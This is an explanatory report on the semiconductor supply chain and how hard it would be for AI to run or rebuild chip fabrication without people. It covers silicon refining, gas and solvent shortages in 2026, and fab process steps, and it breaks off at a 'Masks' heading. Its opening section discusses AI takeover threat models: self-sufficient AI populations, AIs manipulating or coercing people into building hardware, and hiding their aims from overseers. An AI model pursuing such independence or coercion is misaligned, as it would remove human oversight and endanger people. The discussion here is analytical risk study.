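# The Semiconductor Supply Chain and the Difficulty of Bootstrapping Chip Fabrication with AI

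## What would it mean for an AI to bootstrap chip fabrication?

Chip fabrication is the manufacture of electronic circuits on thin discs of silicon. Every processor that runs an AI system comes from this industry, which depends at every stage on people to mine the ores, purify the chemicals, and build and repair the machines. To bootstrap chip fabrication, an AI would have to direct machines to do that work, either to expand the existing industry or to rebuild it if it were lost. Some people who study this possibility want to know how fast an economy could grow once machines can make more machines. Others study the risk that AI systems might turn against people, and it matters a great deal to them whether such systems could replace their own hardware afterwards.

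### Transistors, wafers and fabs

A transistor is a switch for electric current, with no moving parts. It either lets current pass or blocks it, and the two states stand for the digits one and zero, according to ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories. A computer needs a great many reliable switches, but they need not be transistors. Intel's *The Transistor's Pre-History* identifies the vacuum tube as the first reliable electronic switch. Manufacturers use silicon because they can adjust how well it conducts. Adding phosphorus or boron makes it conduct better, according to ASML's *The basics of microchips*. When regions treated this way are arranged in the right pattern, a voltage on one part of the device turns a current through another part on or off.

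A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the metal wiring between them. A modern chip holds billions of transistors, each between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in size, according to *How are microchips made?* by the Belgian research centre imec. Manufacturers build all the transistors on a surface at the same time, in layers. They lay down a thin film of material and coat it with a light-sensitive substance. Then, in a step called lithography, they print the circuit pattern by shining ultraviolet light through a stencil called a mask. A chemical etches away the film wherever the coating no longer covers it, and another step, doping, adds impurities that change how parts of the silicon conduct. According to imec, manufacturers go through these steps hundreds of times, building the transistors first and then the wiring.

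Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of single-crystal silicon, usually 300 mm across, with room for hundreds of chips. The factory is called a fab, and its machines, such as lithography scanners, deposition chambers and etchers, are called tools. ASML's *How microchips are made* describes the precision and cleanliness required. A chip can have up to 100 layers, which must all line up with nanometre precision. Because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, most chipmakers keep the air to no more than 10 particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre, and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. Robots already carry wafers between tools, so a fab described as automated may automate that transport but not the repair of the tools. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, published in December 2025, counts 1,326 fabs in production, including research and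 pilot lines.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If 300 of the 400 chips on a wafer pass their tests, the yield is 75 per cent. The OECD measures a fab's capacity by the number of wafers it can process each month, regardless of yield. A fab could therefore run at full capacity and produce no usable chips, so a claim that an AI could "run a fab" is only interesting if it is about the yield the AI could achieve.

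A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length such as 130 nm, 28 nm or 3 nm. Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* describes how these names stopped matching the chip's actual dimensions. Until the mid-1990s, the number matched both the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Each generation cut both by about 30 per cent, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and so doubled the number that fit in the same space. Then chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than everything else, and later they changed the transistor's shape. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, while Intel's at the 22 nm node had 26 nm gates. For the 5 nm node, Moore gives 48 nm as the distance from one gate to the next and 36 nm from one wire to the next. A smaller number still generally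 means a later process and denser transistors. But in a proposal that an AI could make do with 28 nm chips, "28 nm" identifies a process and its tools, and gives very little information about the dimensions of the chip's parts.

Miners dig quartz, which is silicon dioxide, and furnaces and chemical plants turn it into very pure silicon. Crystal growers melt the silicon and pull it into a single cylindrical crystal, which saws slice into wafers. Fabs build circuits on the wafers, using tools from other factories and gases, metals and chemicals from other mines and plants. Packaging plants cut the finished wafers into chips and enclose each chip in a protective case with electrical connections. Other factories mount the packaged chips in servers, builders put up a data centre to house the servers, and power stations supply its electricity. This work is spread across many countries. In imec's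 sketch, the major chip designers are in Silicon Valley, the advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands, the most advanced processors from Taiwan and advanced memory from South Korea.

### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping an industry means building it in steps, using the equipment from each step to make the equipment for the next. Planners of lunar industry have worked through an example, as an alternative to launching a large factory all at once. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes a 1980 study that called for landing 100 tons of factory hardware on the Moon. That factory would still have needed a fifth of the mass of each new copy to come from Earth, which the field calls 80 per cent closure.

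*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting a space industry with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would be sophisticated but unable to copy themselves. They would use poor materials to make a cruder second generation. Later generations would then improve, which the paper compares to advancing from something like the machinery of the 1700s to that of the present.

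In the lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues propose, chipmaking comes late. Earth at first ships whole machines, then finished boxes of electronics, then only the chips. Lunar factories build lithography machines in the fourth generation and make chips in the fifth. The plan delays chipmaking because the equipment is heavy and would take up much of the young industry's resources. The industry must eventually make its own chips, though, because it grows exponentially and within a few decades even tiny imported chips would cost too much to launch.

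They describe their assessment as very rough. They also expect that after another couple of decades of progress in dexterity, vision and autonomy, robots will build lithography machines as easily as people do. The part of the assessment that matters most here depends on that expectation, which is exactly what people doubt when they doubt that an AI could rebuild the chip industry.

### Four starting points

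An AI on Earth would hardly have to start with the machinery of the 1700s, but arguments differ widely about what it would start with. Four cases cover most of these arguments.

In the *expansion case*, the chip industry is already running with its existing staff, and AI helps them expand it. Binder (2026) considers this case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He starts from today's economy and thinks more people might work in factories in the first years of the boom.

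In the *intact-plant case*, the mines, chemical plants and fabs all still stand, but AI must run them without people. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a dialogue between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a similar case in which people outside the semiconductor industry are still available. Lee supposes that everyone who works in the industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain, and asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the fabs. He thinks it might well take decades.

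In the *salvage case*, the AI has no working chip industry, only what people left behind: processors in data centres and houses, solar panels, and some robots. It has to keep the old chips running until it has rebuilt the industry, but it doesn't need to make new ones soon.

In the *bare-ground case*, the AI starts with a small set of equipment and must make everything else from raw materials. The lunar scheme comes closest to this, but it is easier because finished chips arrive from Earth for several generations.

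An obstacle in one of these cases can be absent from another. Power stations, for example, need people to run them and replace broken parts, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out. In the intact-plant case, fabs and refineries stop when the grid stops, so the AI would need control of the power stations almost from the first day. In the salvage case, an AI could survive the failure of the grid by running on a few processors wired to solar panels and batteries. In the expansion case, the operators are still at work, so the problem doesn't arise. "The grid would collapse within weeks" may therefore be a strong objection to only some proposals, and people who assume different starting points without saying so can argue about it at length.

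### Self-sufficient AI

Much of the recent discussion uses a milestone that Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI*. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and she wanted something more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term she finds too easy to water down. Her milestone is reached when a population of AI systems and its physical infrastructure are self-sufficient, meaning that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure consists of the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots able to build and maintain that industry.

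To keep running, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings around their chips. To multiply, they might at first make their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, if they still relied on hardware like today's, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips, and build data centres and power stations. To keep growing by orders of magnitude, they would also have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short.

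Cotra's definition depends on what AI is deployed to do as well as what it can do. An AI might be capable of operating the robots that maintain power stations while people still did the work themselves. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build and place the robots in time. Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition, because she expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and she wants people who disagree to have to say so.

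An AI population that already ran the whole supply chain would pass her test without bootstrapping anything. Otherwise, it might still pass if it could keep running on salvaged equipment long enough to rebuild. Her test assumes that every human dies but does not specify what survives or how long the recovery takes.

Cotra chose the milestone because it bears on whether AI systems could take over the world. She writes that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would "be taking themselves down with us". AI Impacts makes the same point in reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would lose too, because the people who run the grid and make processors would be dead, and the AI would stop running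 when its hardware failed.

AI Impacts grants that the AI could learn the necessary skills first, but argues that it could only be confident of making chips if it had already made some. People would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims, according to AI Impacts. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals for which its own survival matters, and AI Impacts concedes that an AI without such goals might destroy people and itself together. It also assumes that the AI judges its own skills correctly, since an AI that overrated its ability to run a fab would discover the mistake too late to help anybody.

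An AI also doesn't need to be self-sufficient to be in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work for them. She notes that AIs might also reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, and she warns against putting off safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists. In the dialogue, Cotra and Lee therefore discuss weaker milestones, which depend on how many people an AI population still needs and whether those people need expertise. For some of these milestones, it would be enough to have workers who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them. Lee agrees that this would become possible well before robots could do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

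Views on whether an AI could run or rebuild the chip supply chain alone fall broadly into two camps. One camp thinks the chain is so long, so specialised and so dependent on unwritten know-how and manual work that an AI would need decades to do this, if it ever could. Lee, who is in this camp, gives a median forecast of 50 years for self-sufficient AI. The other camp, which includes Binder and Cotra, thinks that once AI can do the thinking that people do, robots can take over the physical work as well, and the industry can then run and grow without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years.

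## How do quartz, ores and gases become materials fit for chips?

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight, but purifying it enough for chips is difficult. In a common kind of wafer, the manufacturer adds about one boron atom for every 40 million silicon atoms to set how well the wafer conducts. Stray boron from the original rock has to be much rarer than that, or it will overwhelm the intended dose.

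### From quartz to wafers

Refining starts in an arc furnace. Workers load it with lumps of quartz, coal, coke and wood chips, and a current through carbon electrodes heats the mixture to about 2,000 °C. The carbon pulls the oxygen away from the silicon:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Liquid silicon, 98 to 99 per cent pure, flows out at the bottom. This metallurgical-grade silicon is pure enough for aluminium alloys, but it still contains iron, aluminium and calcium, along with tens of parts per million of boron and phosphorus.

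It is hard to purify a solid, so chemical plants turn the silicon into a liquid. They grind it to powder and react it with hydrogen chloride gas at about 300 °C, which gives trichlorosilane:

Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

Trichlorosilane boils at 32 °C. The impurities form chlorides too, but these boil at different temperatures. Boron trichloride boils at about 13 °C and phosphorus trichloride at 76 °C, while iron chloride stays solid until well above 200 °C. Tall distillation columns can therefore separate them from the trichlorosilane. Some boron and phosphorus compounds boil at close to 32 °C, so plants send the liquid through several columns in a row.

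The Siemens process then turns the liquid back into a solid. Operators feed trichlorosilane vapour and hydrogen into a reactor that holds thin silicon rods, which an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C. The gas breaks down on the hot surface and leaves its silicon there:

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

Over several days, the rods grow at least as thick as a person's arm. The product is polysilicon, a solid made of many small crystals. Polysilicon for chips is 99.9999999 to 99.999999999 per cent pure. It has between one foreign atom in a billion and one in a hundred billion.

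A chip needs a single crystal, because electrons scatter at the boundaries between crystals. In the Czochralski method, growers melt polysilicon at 1,414 °C under argon, dip in a small seed crystal, and pull it upwards at around a millimetre a minute while it turns. Silicon from the melt freezes onto the seed and continues its pattern of atoms. This forms a cylinder 300 mm across that can weigh several hundred kilograms.

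Freezing also purifies the silicon, because most foreign atoms fit badly into the crystal and stay behind in the liquid. The segregation coefficient, k, measures this effect. It is the concentration of an impurity in the newly frozen solid divided by its concentration in the liquid. If the melt stays well mixed and starts with an impurity concentration of C₀, then once a fraction g of the melt has frozen, the solid forming at that moment has the concentration

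C = k C₀ (1 − g)^(k − 1)

The results for three impurities, as multiples of C₀, are:

| Impurity | k | First silicon to freeze | Half frozen | Nine-tenths frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.000008 | 0.000008 | 0.000016 | 0.00008 |
| Phosphorus | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.56 |
| Boron | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

Suppose a grower skipped the chemistry and melted metallurgical-grade silicon directly, with 3,000 iron atoms and 30 boron atoms per million. In the ideal case, the tip of the first crystal would contain 0.024 iron atoms per million. If the grower remelted tips like that one and grew a second crystal, its tip would contain less than one iron atom per trillion. The boron would fall only from 30 per million to 24, which is 960 times the dose in the wafer described above. Each further round would remove another fifth, so the grower would need more than thirty rounds and would throw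 away most of the silicon in every one. Distillation has to come first because it removes the boron that freezing leaves in place. (Once the silicon is pure, the same property becomes useful. Boron that a grower adds on purpose spreads almost evenly along the crystal.)

Machines then grind the cylinder to an exact diameter, and wire saws slice it into wafers. Acid removes the surface the saws damaged, and a fine slurry polishes each wafer flat enough for lithography. A finished 300 mm wafer is about 0.8 mm thick. Five companies make most of the world's wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea.

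### The crucible

Molten silicon attacks almost any container. Growers use crucibles of fused quartz, a glass made of silicon dioxide. The melt slowly dissolves the quartz too, but pure quartz adds only silicon and oxygen, and the argon carries most of the oxygen away as silicon monoxide gas. Any impurities in the crucible wall also end up in the melt and contaminate silicon that has already been purified by distillation. The crucible usually cracks as it cools, so growers need a new one for each run, and wafer production requires a steady supply of pure quartz.

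Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual review of minerals, defines high-purity quartz as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Quartz from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, has less than 10. *High Purity Quartz*, a page by The Quartz Corp, one of the two companies that produce it there, attributes this to geological processes that let the rock form with almost no impurities. The companies still have to crush, wash and sort the rock, then treat it with chemicals and heat. *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Konvoy, puts Spruce Pine's share of the world's supply at 70 to 90 per cent. Goodin gives no world total, but ranks the United States first and lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia as other sources.

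Crystal growers have three possible alternatives to Spruce Pine quartz. The first is quartz from China, which announced reserves of over 35 million tons of high-purity quartz in April 2025. Goodin reports that early tests found it 99.995 to 99.998 per cent pure, which leaves 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, at least twice as many as in Spruce Pine quartz. The second is artificially grown quartz, but as-grown crystal cost about $200 a kilogram in 2025, while the most expensive high-purity quartz cost about $12. The third is to burn distilled silicon tetrachloride, a by-product of the Siemens process, to make silica purer than anything from a mine, as makers of optical fibre already do. An AI in the bare-ground case, starting from raw materials, could therefore make its own silica instead of finding another deposit like Spruce Pine. This would take a lot of energy and a working distillation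 plant, which the AI would need for its silicon anyway.

### Chemicals, metals and gases

**Photoresist** is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. It contains a resin, a compound that releases acid when light strikes it, and a solvent that lets the mixture spread evenly. In most modern resists, baking the wafer after exposure lets each acid molecule change the resin in many places, so a small dose of light is enough. This also means that a few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can neutralise the acid and ruin the pattern.

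Suppliers tune each resist to a customer's process, so an ingredient from a new source must be tested. *石腦油斷供引爆連鎖反應 光阻溶劑原料全面漲價 晶片業遭暴擊*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, lists four stages: a performance test, a small trial, a trial on whole batches and final release. Chipmakers usually take about a year to complete them.

**Hydrofluoric acid** dissolves silicon dioxide but hardly touches silicon, so fabs use it to etch oxide films and clean wafers. Chemical plants make it by heating fluorspar, a calcium mineral, with sulphuric acid:

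CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2HF + CaSO₄

Arsenic in the ore tends to distil over with the acid. Since arsenic changes how silicon conducts, refiners oxidise the arsenic into a less volatile compound before distillation. The acid also corrodes glass and many metals, so it can pick up new impurities from tanks and pipes. Suppliers therefore ship it in special plastics.

Fabs rinse wafers with **ultrapure water** between steps. They make it on site by pushing water through membranes, removing ions with resins, and breaking down organic matter with ultraviolet light. The purest water has a resistance of 18.2 megohms across a one-centimetre cube, the limit set by the ions that water itself forms. It readily dissolves traces of its container, so a fab circulates it constantly and cannot usefully stockpile it.

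**Deposition precursors** are gases or volatile liquids that carry an element into a chamber and leave it on the wafer. Tungsten hexafluoride, for example, reacts with hydrogen to leave a film of tungsten. An impurity that evaporates as easily as the precursor can travel with it into the film. **Metal targets** are discs of a metal such as copper, titanium or tantalum. Ions knock atoms off the disc, and the atoms coat the wafer. Refiners have to remove even traces of uranium and thorium from some of these metals, because radiation from those traces can flip a bit in a finished memory chip.

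**Neon** makes up most of the gas in the lasers that produce DUV light, where it helps small amounts of fluorine and either argon or krypton react. Air contains about 18 parts per million of neon, and plants that separate air by cooling and distilling it can collect the neon.

**Helium** carries heat away from wafers in vacuum chambers, where there is no air to do so. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, chipmakers also use it to carry reactive chemicals during deposition and to find leaks, because its atoms slip through gaps too small for other gases. Radioactive decay underground produces helium, which collects in some natural gas deposits. Gas companies separate it out and ship it as a liquid at about −269 °C.

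The table's helium and neon production figures are estimates for 2025 from *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). The purities are typical values, and buyers also set limits on particular elements.

| Input | Function | Typical purity | Leading producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for molten silicon | Over 99.99%; Spruce Pine over 99.999% | United States first in 2025, with two companies at Spruce Pine |
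| Polysilicon | Raw material for wafers | 99.9999999% or better | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (US), Tokuyama (Japan) |
| Photoresist | Takes the circuit pattern | Metals below about one part per billion | Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Fujifilm (all Japan) |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Etches oxide, cleans wafers | Metals in parts per trillion | Stella Chemifa and Morita (Japan), Soulbrain (South Korea) |
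| Ultrapure water | Rinses wafers | 18.2 megohm-centimetres | Each fab makes its own |
| Helium | Cooling, leak tests, carrier gas | 99.997% (Grade A) or better | US 81, Qatar 63 and Russia 18, of 190 million cubic metres |
| Neon | Fills DUV lasers | About 99.999% | US 110, of 800 million litres; the rest from other countries |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Deposits tungsten | About 99.999% or better | Specialist gas makers in Japan, South Korea and China |
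| Metal targets | Coat wafers with metal | 99.999% or better | JX Advanced Metals and Tosoh (Japan), Honeywell (US) |

East Asia dominates several of these rows. BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) counted more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region held over 65 per cent of the world market. In 2025 the OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* still found critical inputs highly concentrated in a few regions.

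### Neon, quartz and gallium

In principle, losing any one of these inputs could stop a fab. But chipmakers have mostly kept producing chips in recent years, even when war, weather and governments cut off several of them.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, were purifying about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Much of their raw gas came from air-separation plants at steelworks. Both companies stopped work, and prices rose several-fold. Chipmakers drew on stocks, ran their lasers on less gas and bought from refiners elsewhere. South Korea began to produce its own neon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Rare-gas supplies from Russia and Ukraine were still limited in 2025, yet Goodin puts world neon output at about 800 million litres in both 2024 and 2025. New suppliers could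 appear within a few years because the raw material is air.

Both companies at Spruce Pine stopped production on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm brought more than 20 inches of rain, and floods tore out over 30 miles of the region's only railway line, according to Konvoy. Production resumed in October, and stocks of quartz and crucibles covered the gap. The timing helped, because demand for high-purity quartz from solar cell makers had fallen that year, according to Goodin. A stoppage of a few weeks when demand was low is weak evidence about what would happen if the mines stayed shut for a year.

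Politics has disrupted supplies of gallium and germanium. China, which produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium, began to require export licences for both in August 2023. It banned exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Prices outside China more than doubled. Processor manufacturing suffered little, mainly because silicon processors use so little of either metal. Gallium goes mostly into radio chips, power electronics and LEDs, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses, though some silicon transistors contain a little germanium. Neither metal is especially rare in the Earth's crust. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium production and germanium largely as a by-product of zinc production, so a country that wants its own supply has to add equipment to aluminium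 and zinc plants.

### The helium shortage of 2026

The war between the United States and Iran has been a harsher test. It closed the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February 2026 and cut off Qatar, which had produced a third of the world's helium. Strikes also damaged Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar produces its helium. Qatar said the damage had cut its yearly helium exports by 14 per cent and could take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*.

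The countries that make the most advanced chips were badly exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea got 64.7 per cent of its helium from Qatar (Tom's Hardware). Russia then imposed temporary controls on its helium exports in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*), and China restricted its own in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

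By October, spot prices had tripled and American helium exports had risen by 70 per cent, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July all three were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country. Suppliers drew down reserves in underground salt caverns. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, rationed its helium. Polar's president, Surya Iyer, told CBS News that 40 to 50 per cent of the machines in a fab use helium and that everything would shut down without it.

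No plants seem to have shut down, though. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had heard of no closures when she spoke for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), published in November. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. Companies have reason to reassure their customers, so the lack of reported closures is better evidence.

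Fabs kept running partly because they needed much less helium than the world produced without Qatar, and could afford to outbid most other users for it. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, according to a trade association figure quoted by CBS News, which would be about 38 million cubic metres a year. Countries other than Qatar still produced about 127 million. At the 2025 base price of about $12 a cubic metre, a year's helium for all the world's fabs cost less than half a billion dollars, a tiny sum next to chip sales. A laboratory at the University of Chicago, however, was offered only half of the previous year's amount by its supplier, and its staff had to decide which of their magnets to give up.

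Substitutes helped less. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon could replace helium for cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much. Even if neon were affordable, there would not be enough of it. The world's 800 million litres (0.8 million cubic metres) of neon equal about 2 per cent of the helium that chipmakers use. Goodin notes that other inert gases can replace helium where a process only needs an unreactive atmosphere. Fabs have no good alternative for leak detection or for cooling wafers.

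### A shortage of solvent

The same war also cut off supplies of naphtha, a more ordinary material. Naphtha is a light liquid refined from crude oil. Chemical plants crack it into propylene, convert the propylene into propylene oxide, and use that to make PGME and PGMEA, two solvents that photoresist makers need. Japan imported 60 per cent of its naphtha in 2024, and 73.6 per cent of those imports came from the Middle East, according to Shida in *Japan's Naphtha Shock*. So about 44 per cent of Japan's naphtha supply was at risk when the strait closed.

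In April 2026 Japanese suppliers warned Samsung and SK Hynix that they could not get enough of the solvents. Six of Japan's twelve naphtha crackers had cut production, and the price of PGMEA had risen 40 to 50 per cent, according to 鉅亨網. The suppliers considered buying from China or South Korea, but their customers would have had to retest the resists. Taiwanese solvent companies expected little effect. One had its own storage tanks and enough raw material to last until July, according to 聯合新聞網's *日半導體溶劑廠示警斷供 三星、SK 海力士拉警報 我業者評估影響有限*. Others found that the material was available but could not get ships to carry it, so they bought from nearer ports at higher prices.

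At the start of July, higher costs were spreading but there was no direct shortage of chips (Chiang, 2026, *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials*). Stocks had made up for much of the disrupted supply, but they were running down. In June, materials suppliers were trying to rebuild depleted inventories (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock*). South Korea's reserves of high-purity carbon dioxide had also fallen below normal (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten*).

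### Rare deposits and rare suppliers

Helium and natural high-purity quartz depend on unusual geology. Helium supply is vulnerable because companies extract it in only a small number of places, but the world is not about to run out. Goodin gives about 8.5 billion cubic metres of recoverable helium in the United States and 31.3 billion of identified resources elsewhere. If producers could extract all of it, that would last about two centuries at the 2025 rate.

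The raw materials for photoresist, hydrofluoric acid, neon and tungsten hexafluoride are fairly common, but there are too few purification plants that chipmakers have approved. Building more plants can fix this shortage. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a Japanese resist maker, completed one in South Korea in September 2026 for about $73 million (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*), well under a hundredth of the cost of a leading-edge fab. In the expansion case, where AI helps the existing industry to grow, money is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on these materials, and time matters more. Growing demand for AI chips and memory had already pushed up the price of tungsten hexafluoride by June, because suppliers held low stocks and could add little capacity quickly (Liang, 2026, *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*). An AI might design a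 better purification plant in a day, but it would still have to run test wafers through a fab to check that the product worked.

In the intact-plant case, where AI must run the existing mines and plants without people, hospitals, balloon sellers and university laboratories would no longer compete for helium, so the chip industry could have all of it. But helium is a by-product of natural gas, which companies extract mainly because people buy the gas. Neon comes from air-separation plants that mostly serve steelworks and other heavy industry, gallium comes from aluminium refining, and resist solvents come from oil. These industries run mainly to meet other demand, and chipmakers buy a small share of their output. To make only chips, an AI would have to keep enough of each industry running to supply that share, or find another way to make the material. An AI in the salvage case could delay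 this for as long as its old processors lasted.

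## How does a fab turn a wafer into a working processor?

A fab spends several months on each wafer, repeating the cycle of deposition, lithography and etching with different materials and patterns. The individual steps are fairly well understood, but the process is difficult because there are so many of them and a mistake in almost any one can ruin the chip. An AI processor also needs memory chips, which come from other fabs, and a package that joins the chips.

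### One layer

Suppose the transistors on a wafer are complete and the chip needs another level of copper wiring. The fab makes it in roughly ten steps:

1. In a deposition chamber, gases react and leave a thin insulating film on the wafer.
2. A coating tool drips photoresist onto the spinning wafer, which spreads it evenly, and a hotplate drives off the solvent.
3. A scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light, one rectangle at a time, and lines it up with the layer beneath to within a few nanometres.
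4. A developer liquid washes away the exposed resist, which leaves openings where the wires will run.
5. An etcher cuts trenches into the insulator through these openings. It uses a plasma, which is a gas that an electric field has broken into ions and reactive fragments. Another plasma then burns off the remaining resist.
6. Deposition tools line the trenches with a barrier metal such as tantalum, because copper that leaked into the silicon would spoil the transistors. An electroplating bath then fills the trenches with copper until they overflow.
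7. A furnace anneals the wafer: the heat makes small copper crystals merge into larger ones, which conduct better.
8. A polisher grinds away the copper above the trenches with a rotating pad and a slurry. The surface has to end up flat, or parts of the next pattern will print out of focus.
9. Brushes and chemical baths remove the slurry and any loose particles.
10. Measuring tools check the width and alignment of the wires and look for defects, usually on a sample of the wafers.

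For many transistor layers, the fab dopes the silicon instead of depositing copper. An implanter fires boron or phosphorus ions into the silicon through the openings in the resist. The ions damage the crystal, so the fab briefly anneals the wafer at around 1,000 °C, which repairs the crystal and lets the new atoms take up positions in the silicon lattice.

EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, points out that the order of the steps varies from layer to layer. A wafer therefore returns to the same kinds of tools dozens of times, rather than moving down an assembly line like a car, and wafers at every other stage need those tools too.

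### From bare silicon to a finished wafer

A fab builds the transistors first. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has been producing 2 nm chips in volume since late 2025 (Jacobs, *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*). The transistors in these chips have a gate that surrounds a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets. To make the stack, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches them into narrow strips. It then dissolves the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets suspended above the wafer, as the consultancy SFA Oxford describes it. Finally, it coats every side of each sheet with an insulator and a metal gate. The fab then adds the wiring, often in more than a dozen levels, with the finest wires at the bottom.

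Each pattern needs a mask, so the number of mask layers is a fair guide to how long a process is. EmbeddedRelated quotes figures that Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, gave in 2017, when the 7 nm and 5 nm numbers were still forecasts. The last column is based on EmbeddedRelated's working range of one to two days per layer.

| Node | Mask layers | Days per wafer |
|---|---|---|
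| 28 nm | 40–50 | 40–100 |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | 60–120 |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 80–170 |
| 5 nm, without EUV | about 100 | 100–200 |

EUV lithography has since slowed this growth. With DUV light, a fab has to split a very dense pattern between several masks and print it in several passes, each with its own coating, etching and cleaning. EUV can often print the same pattern in one pass, which removes many steps, according to *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography* (Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin, 2024). But denser designs soon offset part of this reduction. TSMC's first 3 nm process had about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number at 5 nm, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Present EUV scanners would again need three or four masks for some wiring patterns on future nodes, while imec's *High NA EUV lithography* describes printing them in one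 exposure with a newer type of scanner.

Counts of process steps vary a lot. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* gives 200 to 500 for nodes of 40 nm and above, and 1,000 to 2,000 for 16 nm and below. The US Semiconductor Industry Association gave a figure of up to 1,400 in 2021, while Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) mentions "some 5,000 steps". The counts differ partly because newer processes have more steps, and partly because people disagree about whether a rinse or a measurement counts as a step.

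The industry association put the average time in the fab at about 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2 nm. Ishimaru, of the new Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, says nearly six months, but his company markets itself on speed and so benefits if the usual process looks slow.

Wafers spend most of this time waiting in front of machines. Fabs keep their expensive tools busy, and busy tools have long queues. In the simplest model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random and processing times vary randomly, a wafer's average time at a machine is

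T = t / (1 − u)

where t is the average processing time and u is the fraction of the time that the machine is working. At 50 per cent use, a wafer spends twice the processing time there. At 90 per cent, it spends ten times as long. Fabs schedule wafers better than this model assumes, but the lesson carries over: a fab can always speed up its wafers by making fewer of them. A company with loans to repay rarely wants to. An AI that needed knowledge more urgently than chips might run a fab half empty.

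### Masks

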